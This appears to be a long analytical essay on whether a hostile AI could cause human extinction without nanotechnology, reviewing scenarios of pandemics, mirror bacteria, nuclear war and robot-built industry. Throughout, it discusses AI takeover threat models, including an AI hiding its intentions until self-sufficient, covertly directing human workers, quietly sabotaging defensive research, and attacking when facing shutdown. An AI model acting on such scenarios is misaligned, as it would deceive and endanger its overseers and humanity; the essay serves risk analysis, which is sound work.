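Defenders of the extinction argument can reply that an AI could use different tools for different jobs, one after another. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government might handle an AI crisis, describes an AI that escapes control and starts a pandemic, which people mistake for terrorism or a natural outbreak. Further pandemics and famine then greatly reduce the population. The AI also researches robotics, nanomachines and chip manufacturing to rebuild what it needs.

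Wasil and colleagues offer this scenario as an illustration and consider it quite unlikely on its own. They think an AI this capable would probably have better plans, such as using nanomachines to kill most human leaders, defeat the armies and then build data centres and power plants "like termites". So nanotechnology appears even in an account written to show a sequence of events, though the original scenario could perhaps work with robots alone, and it stops short of extinction.

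An AI that does the jobs in sequence loses both speed and surprise. The first pandemic is a warning, even if people misread it, and the AI then has to survive on whatever still works while it rebuilds. A commenter on LessWrong observed that Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war before it has a robot industry, which damages its ability to build one.

In another thread, a defender of the sequence tried to show how little an AI would need by imagining that everyone on Earth suddenly died, leaving behind one AI as clever as John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could scavenge more chips and panels and build more robots, and the growing population of AIs could take as long as necessary to learn how to make chips. The defender's opponent had expected the power grid to fail within days or weeks, and the AI with it. After learning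 that this AI had its own solar power, the opponent agreed that it could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

That concession means that slow rebuilding might be enough for an AI with nobody left to oppose it. But the thought experiment begins with everybody already dead, and without nanotechnology a weapon may leave survivors. Another commenter argued that survivors would make little difference, because the AI would only have to weaken civilisation until it was no longer a threat, and could deal with the remaining people later. The LessWrong user who wrote the post on robotic infrastructure replied that this was riskier for the AI, because people would have time to understand what was happening, and their resistance might then look more like the Allies fighting the Nazis than like a few rebels hiding from robots.

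### Waiting for the robots

The AI could avoid this dangerous gap by leaving people alone until it no longer needed them. Ajeya Cotra calls AI at this stage "self-sufficient". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra describes AI systems connected to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, so that they could maintain and expand themselves even if a plague killed every human.

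This reply weakens the argument more than any other because it accepts every step except the assumption that the world will stay as it is today. Once people have built a self-sufficient robot economy, an AI would need only a weapon, so a sudden attack would be possible without nanotechnology.

People would probably help an AI become self-sufficient. One commenter expects companies to be happy to buy data centres that robots maintain, and to supply any parts the AI can't yet make. The forum post answering point 2 argued that an AI would gain by cooperating with people. A reader replied that an unfriendly AI would cooperate, but would check at every step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop.

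Nobody knows how long an AI would have to wait before it could manage without people. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that he expects superintelligent AIs to create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories, much as countries converted their factories in wartime. If the change takes decades instead, people will have that long to discover what the AI wants or replace it with a better one. The AI would also have to keep its intentions secret throughout. It would not have to hide the robots, because people would want them, but everyone could then see when AI was close to managing without us. That would warn people that an attack had become possible, though perhaps not that one was coming.

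The LessWrong post that sets out the four criteria also describes a less patient AI, in a world where both nanotechnology and superintelligence are impossible. This AI gains power in one country behind a human figurehead, spends about a year having robots build more robots, and then attacks everybody else. According to the post, the main difficulty would be chip factories. The robot industry would also have to grow until it was comparable to the whole world economy, which could be hard to hide, and other AIs might take over other countries in the meantime. The post gives these same difficulties as reasons for thinking nanotechnology necessary, so its slower scenario shows that extinction might be possible without nanotechnology, but not that it would be sudden.

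### Keeping some people at work

If an AI can't replace its workers, it could keep them. AI Impacts doubts that this would be easy, because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills. These people are spread across many countries and have different loyalties, so persuading them all would be much harder than persuading one laboratory assistant.

However, an AI that controlled workers' instructions and wages might get a great deal of work out of them without their knowing it was in charge. A commenter pointed out that most workers do as they are told, and that police officers will arrest someone because a computer shows a warrant.

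This reply accepts that extinction would not happen while the AI needed human workers. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that would be long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they argue that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. A person working with a chess program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone, and they expect the same to become true of building power plants and designing experiments. If they are right, the AI would need human labour only temporarily, and extinction could follow. How soon would depend on how quickly machines could take over the remaining jobs, so this reply needs the same robots as the plan to wait, although the AI would already be in control.

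### An AI that does not mind dying

An AI that didn't care about its own survival could use a weapon as soon as it had one, so under this reply the attack could still be just as fast and secret.

An AI willing to destroy itself by killing everyone would lack the usual motive for doing so. AI Impacts notes that the long-term goals that might lead an AI to kill everyone also give it a reason to stay alive, and that without them it has less reason to kill anyone. People do sometimes commit murder-suicide, so the possibility deserves some attention, but it is a different danger from the one in "AGI Ruin". A suicidal AI would also be unable to look for survivors afterward.

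An AI that wanted to survive might still kill everyone before knowing whether it could manage without them. AI Impacts thinks this would be an unacceptable gamble for an AI with long-term goals. But if people were about to shut the AI down for good, even a small chance of managing without them would be better than none. The AI might also overestimate its abilities. The assumption that an AI will not kill the people it depends on is therefore reasonable for one that is secure and careful, but less reliable for one that is facing permanent shutdown or misjudges its abilities.

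### Which conclusions are in danger

The argument is a serious objection to sudden extinction while people still do most of the physical work. An AI without nanotechnology would then have to accept a visible build-up, a long and risky recovery, continued dependence on people, or its own probable death. The objection weakens as robots become able to do more of that work.

The objection applies to sudden extinction, not to takeover. The post that makes the clearest case that nanotechnology is needed says an AI could rule the world by forcing people to work for it, without killing anybody or owning any robots. In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the AI has to defeat governments, armies and other large organisations, after which individual people offer almost no resistance. Humanity has then lost, whether or not the AI ever kills anyone. The objection also doesn't affect Karnofsky's argument in *AI could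 defeat all of us combined* or the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

People who worry about "AI risk" may therefore agree on the danger but need quite different protections. A LessWrong commenter thought the measures likely to prevent a sudden attack had almost nothing in common with those likely to stop people from slowly becoming irrelevant. Another added that laws against a sudden attack have to be in place before it begins, whereas people may still be able to change the rules during a slower takeover.

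## Could pathogens or other weapons kill everyone?

Most writers suggest that an AI without nanotechnology could use an engineered disease to kill people. Whether a disease would be enough depends on how many people would have to die, and accounts of AI catastrophe are often vague about that number.

### How many people have to die

Causing civilisation to collapse is much harder than causing mass death, and causing human extinction is much harder still.

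In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Civilisation survived that pandemic. For it to collapse, so many people would have to die or stop working that law enforcement and supplies of food, water and power failed. Even very high death rates may not cause such a collapse. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* that the great bubonic plagues killed between a quarter and half of the people in the regions they struck, and that civilisation there faltered but recovered.

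A disease would have to be far deadlier than past plagues to cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million.

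The last survivors would also be the hardest people to kill. Immune systems differ, so some people might live through an infection that killed almost everyone else. Others would never catch it. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists people with access to bunkers, submarine crews (the "sardines") and dozens of remote, isolated peoples. Many more would isolate themselves once they heard the news, while doctors and governments worked on tests, treatments and vaccines. However, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would not have to kill everyone directly if it left survivors who could not support themselves or have children.

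A takeover may not require mass death, as the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million people. The comparison slightly overstates how easily an AI could force a surrender, because the German army had already invaded and the Dutch expected most people to survive the occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to exterminate them would have less reason to give up, though conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer.

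### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025, Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They gave no probability because they doubted that such estimates help governments make decisions.

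The team took three threats that people often describe as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each one. None of the three involves nanotechnology, so the study comes close to testing whether the argument holds without it.

The team found nuclear weapons the least able to kill everyone. It concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Scientists disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. One group, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises, estimated that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more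 than five billion people, which would still leave around three billion alive. Another group predicted much less smoke.

Disease was more worrying. The team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle to killing everyone was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to infect them somehow or kill them by other means.

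Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live in. An AI would have to do this without international monitors stopping it. Nobody could hide from such deliberate climate change, which the RAND team calls geoengineering, but it would be very slow and very hard to keep secret.

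The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed with any of these methods:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society began to fall apart.

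Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. The team expected to find no convincing scenario but found two that might work, though both would be immensely difficult.

The Existential Risk Observatory mainly objects that RAND studied the wrong question, because an AI that already controlled the world could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it wanted. A commenter replied that this changed the standard for judging the study, since RAND had deliberately limited it to ways of killing everyone. The study is good evidence that direct extermination is difficult, but it provides little evidence about takeover.

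The Observatory also saw no reason for an advanced AI to limit itself to three methods that people already know about. The same commenter wanted at least one example of another method, which raises the same question as the chess analogy: whether someone has to name the winning move.

### How likely is a biological extinction?

ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural disease causing human extinction by itself. Such a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and then kill them or make them infertile. Disease played a part in only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

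Engineered diseases are more contentious. Ord puts the chance that one will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30. The philosopher David Thorstad reviewed Ord's case in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) and found hardly any argument for that figure. Ord describes a Soviet weapons programme that employed 9,000 scientists and built huge stockpiles. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how poorly the programme did, citing an expert who concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also cites a thousand-page study, commissioned by the US government, of research that can make germs more dangerous. The largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, about 1% of humanity.

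In the comments, Steven Byrnes replied that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, and that biotechnology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than anything the Soviet Union had, though nobody can have evidence about it yet. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. A more serious objection was to Thorstad's statement that "most experts" are deeply sceptical of Ord's number. One reader looked up the support for this and found two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four.

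The readers also brought up a forecasting tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) answered the question. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a similar range.

| Whose estimate | What it covers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic by 2100 | 1 in 30 |
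| Specialists in the tournament | Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 1 in 100 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | The same | 1 in 10,000 |
| Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours | Extinction from a biological catastrophe within 100 years | More than 1 in 10,000, perhaps as high as 1 in 100 |

Ord's figure covers a broader event than the others, because an existential catastrophe also includes a permanent collapse with survivors. The specialists may not be typical of their profession, as about 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting. Even so, a hundredfold gap between two groups answering the same question suggests that nobody has a reliable way to answer it.

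Ord and Thorstad mainly discuss laboratories, governments and terrorists. Thorstad's historical evidence is weaker when applied to a superintelligence, which might succeed where 9,000 Soviet scientists failed. But anyone who makes this argument is relying on a general belief about intelligence and has not shown that a disease could kill everyone.

### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of 38 biologists warned that mirror bacteria might get past several of the defences that protect people from disease. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life almost always uses the same form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite one throughout.

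Nobody has made a mirror organism. In Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, two of the biologists write that it could become possible within 10 to 30 years, and that some members of the group had worked towards it for years before changing their minds. The group published its warning in Science as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that the group wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism.

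Immune systems find and attack germs with molecules that must fit the germ's own, and the creatures that eat bacteria face a similar constraint. They reason that these defences may fail against mirror bacteria because the shapes don't match, as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. The *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, a study behind the warning, concluded that hardy mirror bacteria could plausibly, and even probably, spread through the environment with no natural controls. They could then cause dangerous infections in people and an unprecedented range of other animals and plants.

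Mirror bacteria are the closest substitute anyone has proposed for the machines in "AGI Ruin". Like Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria, they would copy themselves outdoors and enter people's bodies, and might meet very little natural resistance. They would not need the mechanosynthesis that diamondoid bacteria require, only the kind of chemistry living cells already use. They also weaken the argument that isolated groups would survive. A remote community can escape an epidemic that passes from person to person, but it would have more trouble escaping an organism that lived in its surroundings and killed its crops.

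Unlike the diamondoid bacteria in Yudkowsky's story, mirror bacteria could not build anything for the AI. They also have no timer, so people in some places would probably fall ill long before people in others. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped write the technical report, said that the consequences "could be globally disastrous", which is a weaker claim than that humanity could go extinct.

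Researchers still take the danger of mirror life seriously, but they have not become much more certain about it. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) records a workshop on the subject, not a consensus. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that many scientists expect people to be able to make mirror organisms eventually. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) still describes them as hypothetical and says only that they "might" evade immune systems. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating them would be a very bad idea, and adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think.

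RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government start early on slow measures such as laws and treaties, and treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies", which suggests that Kalra and colleagues would not want to rely on countermeasures. A ban would stop people from doing most of the work of creating mirror life before a hostile AI existed, but it would not stop an AI with its own laboratory.

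### What AI can do in biology now

AI companies have treated biological weapons as a serious risk since at least 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with an AI agent in July. Neither company had shown that its model could provide such help.

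Outside researchers disagree about how much difference AI makes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the disagreement to limited evidence, since nobody has yet carried out a large biological attack with AI's help. Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity*. They said that biological weapons are hard to make for many reasons and that AI may not change this much in the near future.

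In one study, beginners tried laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than the models, according to *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post concludes that "the hands are still the hard part". But critics of the study think it had too few participants to detect a moderate benefit, and AI may help experienced scientists more than it helps beginners.

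These findings have little bearing on extinction. A company that tests whether its model could help somebody cause a disaster does not learn whether a disease could reach isolated people, such as a submarine crew. Even a model that succeeded at every such test would only have brought mass death closer, not extinction. The more comforting results are just as limited, because a beginner asking a chatbot for advice is very different from a superintelligence directing skilled staff. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Yudkowsky's argument is about much more capable AI, which that finding does not cover.

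The human record may also mislead because an AI cannot catch a disease. A speaker in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed argued that even capable groups avoid biological weapons, partly because they cannot protect themselves. An AI would have to worry only about its workers.

### Defences, and who controls them

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin disputes the plague scenario in *AI 2027*, partly by estimating how much defenses could reduce transmission. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut it by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known. Its R₀, the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune, is usually estimated at 12 to 18. An outbreak dies out when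 each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so these measures could just about stop measles.

The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Buterin also wants sensors that would spot unfamiliar viruses in the environment, which would make it much harder for a disease to spread worldwide unnoticed. He admits that these measures don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, but doubts that either could produce the sudden, clean victory in the scenario.

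Buterin argues that the defences only have to make an attack likely to fail in part, even if people would fare badly in such a war. An AI that already holds a powerful position would then have a lot to lose by attacking, and might not try. This is a good argument about an AI that can get most of what it wants peacefully, but the risk of partial failure would not deter one that expected people to shut it down.

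Buterin's plan depends on three conditions. The hostile AI must not control all the local authorities that run physical security, be able to hack every defence at once, or have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. Kokotajlo thinks these conditions would fail. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, he argued that an AI in charge of research could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that nobody could prove anything was wrong because experts never agree on which projects matter most.

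Tom Davidson, another commenter, was more hopeful. He said the company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he was imagining a company where the managers trusted it and a few employees were worried.

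Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about rival AIs. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thought six months would matter less, because building the physical equipment for a takeover would take years. Nanotechnology might reduce those years to days, so Davidson's answer is much stronger if nanotechnology isn't available.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, doubted that people would build such defences even if they could. He pointed out that after COVID-19, governments neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in defences. According to 80,000 Hours, US spending on biodefence did grow from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion, which it considers modest.

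Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be much less tidy than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single blow. He explained that he and his co-authors had been trying to keep the story short. He still expected humanity to lose, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

### Several attacks, then a search for survivors

A defender of the extinction argument can appeal to a combination of threats instead of a single weapon that kills everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that the most plausible way for disease to play the main part in an extinction may be for one or more pathogens to act in combination with other factors. Nuclear war, for instance, would probably not kill everyone, but it would leave people far less able to deal with a plague.

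Adding a second weapon raises the death toll only if it kills people the first would miss. A nuclear war and an epidemic might both leave survivors on the same remote islands, in which case using both would help the attacker less than one might expect. Mirror bacteria or heat-trapping gases could reach those islands, but they would act slowly.

An AI could also look for the survivors afterwards, as the drones do in *AI 2027*. The forum post about bunkers and submarines doubts that any plague could kill everyone, but makes an exception for a hostile superintelligence that could hunt everybody down. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI in control would have billions of years to finish.

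This is probably the best answer to RAND's point about isolated communities. But it lacks the sudden ending of "AGI Ruin", since some people would survive the first attack and know they had an enemy. It also assumes that the AI's drones, and the computers directing them, would still work after most of the people who maintained them had died.

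## Could robots and ordinary factories replace human industry?

Without self-copying molecular machines, an AI that killed most of humanity would have to run its power stations and make its chips with the kinds of robots and factories that people already know how to build. Whether it could keep itself running would therefore depend largely on how soon those robots and factories could operate without people.

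### AI that could outlive its makers

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters. Cotra defines AIs as self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Knowing how to do the work is not enough to meet this definition. An AI might understand power stations perfectly, but if people still ran them, it might not get robots into place quickly enough after those people died. But Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable of the work, because AI companies want chips faster and more cheaply and could take over the jobs of slow suppliers.

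The AIs would also have to grow in number. At first they could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would need new mines, chip factories and power plants, and substitutes for whatever ran short. Cotra imagines that AIs may eventually run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours. But she puts these machines at the end of a long period of growth, so her milestone doesn't require nanotechnology.

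An industry could be self-sufficient but very inefficient. In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three levels of automation, which she calls adequacy, parity and supremacy. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle if nobody drove or directed them. At parity, losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes a computer play worse.

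The relevant industry is the one that makes and powers AI. If robots could only just run it without people, killing everyone might cut its output by 99%. An AI might accept that loss if it had no enemies left, but could hardly risk it otherwise.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She put the chance for 2026 alone at 2.5%, according to a summary of her predictions in Planned Obsolescence. In Asterisk, she defended the ten-year forecast against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance within twenty years at less than 10%. His middle guess was fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

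Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have repeatedly taken longer to spread than their early success suggested. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small robots were delivering lunches along the pavement. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits all contributed. Waymo's self-driving cars took years to go from handling 99% of situations to handling nearly all of them, and the company now needs more years to build enough cars.

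He expects humanoid robots to follow the same course. Once someone has a prototype that can do what a person can, he thinks it will take another ten to twenty years to produce between 100 million and a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

Cotra answers that robot bodies may already be nearly good enough. She thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, which she believes was also the main problem with self-driving cars. If that is right, better AI could make existing robots useful. She also expects robots to gain many physical skills at about the same time. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but later a single kind of training produced AIs that could write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. She thinks training robots on a wide range of physical tasks will give them similarly broad abilities.

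Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. The human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. The interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested that robots might make up for this with other kinds of sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar because their cameras see less well than human eyes. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

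His argument about durability is harder to answer. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. If a motor in the robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying, however good its software is.

Neither Cotra nor Lee ruled out nanotechnology. Cotra described two routes to self-sufficiency, one through humanoid robots and the other through a superintelligence that directs laboratory work until it has tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. She said it was hard to show that the second route was very unlikely, while Lee thought it might take decades. Cotra's ten-year forecast is based mainly on the automation of factories and software that companies are already attempting, but anyone who thinks nanotechnology is impossible should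 probably lower it a little.

### The jobs that keep a chip running

Electricity is the most urgent need. Robots would have to maintain power plants, transmission lines and data centers as soon as people were gone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, reports that a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 demonstrated power facility inspection at a robot conference in Beijing in August 2026. Repairing a fault after a storm would be much harder than that demonstration.

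Everything else depends on moving things around. A self-driving truck can carry a load across a continent, but Lee points out that somebody still has to unload it. He sees the same pattern in factories, where a simple robot fixed to the floor can often do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid could, as long as a person brings it parts. Companies therefore have good reason to automate most of a job and pay somebody to do the rest.

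These leftover tasks are scattered around the world. Chipmakers need very pure quartz from specialised mines. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do what the machinery can't. Other people climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl under floors to connect them. An AI could not bring all these workers together in one town, so it would need robots in all these places to replace them.

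Chip factories pose a different problem because they depend on the unwritten knowledge that AI Impacts described. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. He reasons that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the setting that stops a particular machine from going wrong.

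Cotra answers that AI companies may already have trained their systems to do this work, since it would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently clever AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. This second answer assumes that the AI can get by while doing the job badly. Lee also wonders how profitable it would be to replace the workers. He supposes that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines, so removing them might not make a factory run much faster. Cotra and Collier reply that replacing workers would make new factories easier to open. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to satisfy its customers, and a shortage of trained people has hampered attempts to make more chips in America.

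Repair may therefore be the hardest work to automate. Operating a machine involves doing much the same thing every day, which suits a robot, but each repair can involve a different fault, often in a place that is hard to reach. Teaching a robot to maintain an obscure component is also less profitable than teaching it to make chips. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would learn the obscure jobs along with the common ones. That is plausible, but it makes her forecast depend on a kind of robot that nobody has yet produced.

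Nobody knows how many people AI systems currently depend on. Cotra guesses tens of millions and wants someone to map the whole supply chain to find out. She thinks millions of robots could plausibly need only thousands of human helpers one day, while Lee expects the number of helpers to stay far higher. The number matters because an AI might be able to bribe or coerce a few thousand people, but could hardly do that to tens of millions without anyone noticing.

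### What today's robots can do

Factories had a record five million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. Most industrial robots are programmable arms fixed in place. IFR (2026) also reports shipments of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

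Humanoids are much rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. The federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025 (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 and just over 22,000 from two research companies. It also reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped more than 30,000. Tao and Zhang cite a figure of more than 40,000 for China's shipments, from another Chinese industry report. Some of these counts presumably include machines that others leave out.

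Counterpoint Research, which counted the 22,000, says this was nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025. It counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

Few of these robots do the work that an AI would need. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, education, research or collecting training data, according to Counterpoint figures in Yang (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 19% were for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% (roughly 3,000 robots) were for manufacturing, and 5% were for logistics. Eastmoney reports that robots serving the public in parks and shops accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

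Humanoid robots have made some progress in factories. Yang reports that humanoids from the Chinese company AgiBot now work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that a rival's robots passed their acceptance tests on a line at the battery maker CATL in March. However, these reports give little information about how often the robots break down or how much help they need. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September, told the Global Times that prototypes, mass production and long-term maintenance were "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the federation thinks humanoids need human-level dexterity and productivity to fill gaps in the workforce.

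Investors and regulators have also become more cautious. In September 2026 Boston Dynamics, one of the best-known robot makers, shelved plans to go public, and Chinese regulators slowed a rush of stock market listings by humanoid robot companies (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026).

Cotra and Lee had named the evidence that would change their minds, and both want to track the number of humanoids and what they can do. Cotra would also track the quality of robot hands and the share of chipmaking and power production that machines handle. She would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics made no progress for a couple of years. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair, but he said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have since risen rapidly, so by Lee's test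 the evidence has moved towards Cotra's view. But a robot bought to dance at a shopping centre is weaker evidence than one that replaces an electrician, and we would learn more from better figures on repair than from another jump in sales.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world, has tried to estimate how fast an economy of robots could grow. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages.

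1. AIs direct human workers. The AIs do the planning and engineering, and people supply the hands. Forethought argues that physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. Factories run entirely by AI make more robots and more factories. With today's physical technology, Forethought argues, the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Nanotechnology replaces the robots. Very small machines build almost anything that physics allows.

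In Forethought's account, nanotechnology is the last stage and comes after robots have already replaced human industry. If Forethought is right about the first two stages, an AI could have its own industry without nanotechnology, though nanotechnology would make that industry grow faster.

The first stage resembles a scenario Cotra and Lee discussed, in which an AI watches through head-mounted cameras and tells people exactly what to do through earpieces. Lee thought this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything, although he hoped people would refuse to live that way. They might not refuse if it looked like an ordinary, well-paid job.

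The estimate of one year for the second stage assumes that AI has already automated all mental work, so it does not mean that robots will start doubling every year from now. The slowest part of the system also limits the rest. If robot factories could double in a year but chip factories needed three years, a shortage of chips would soon slow robot production.

In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and how natural resources might limit it. They argue that a country with twice its rival's output might gain the equivalent of thirty years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. An AI that controlled such a country could therefore win a conflict using only robots, though other governments would have seen its economy pulling ahead.

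A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested a technology halfway between robots and nanotechnology. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight every one to three days, and insects can rebuild their bodies through metamorphosis. The reader imagined breeding huge numbers of small creatures and merging them into large "biorobots" that would build factories. This would avoid long supply chains, and the reader thought it would probably be easier than nanotechnology. But animals do not merge into larger working animals, and nobody knows how to make them.

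### Ten doublings

Doubling a quantity ten times multiplies it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The time it takes to grow about a thousandfold therefore depends only on how long each doubling takes.

| Time to double | Basis | Time for thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 years | The world's industrial robots, at the 9% growth that IFR reports for 2025 | About 80 years |
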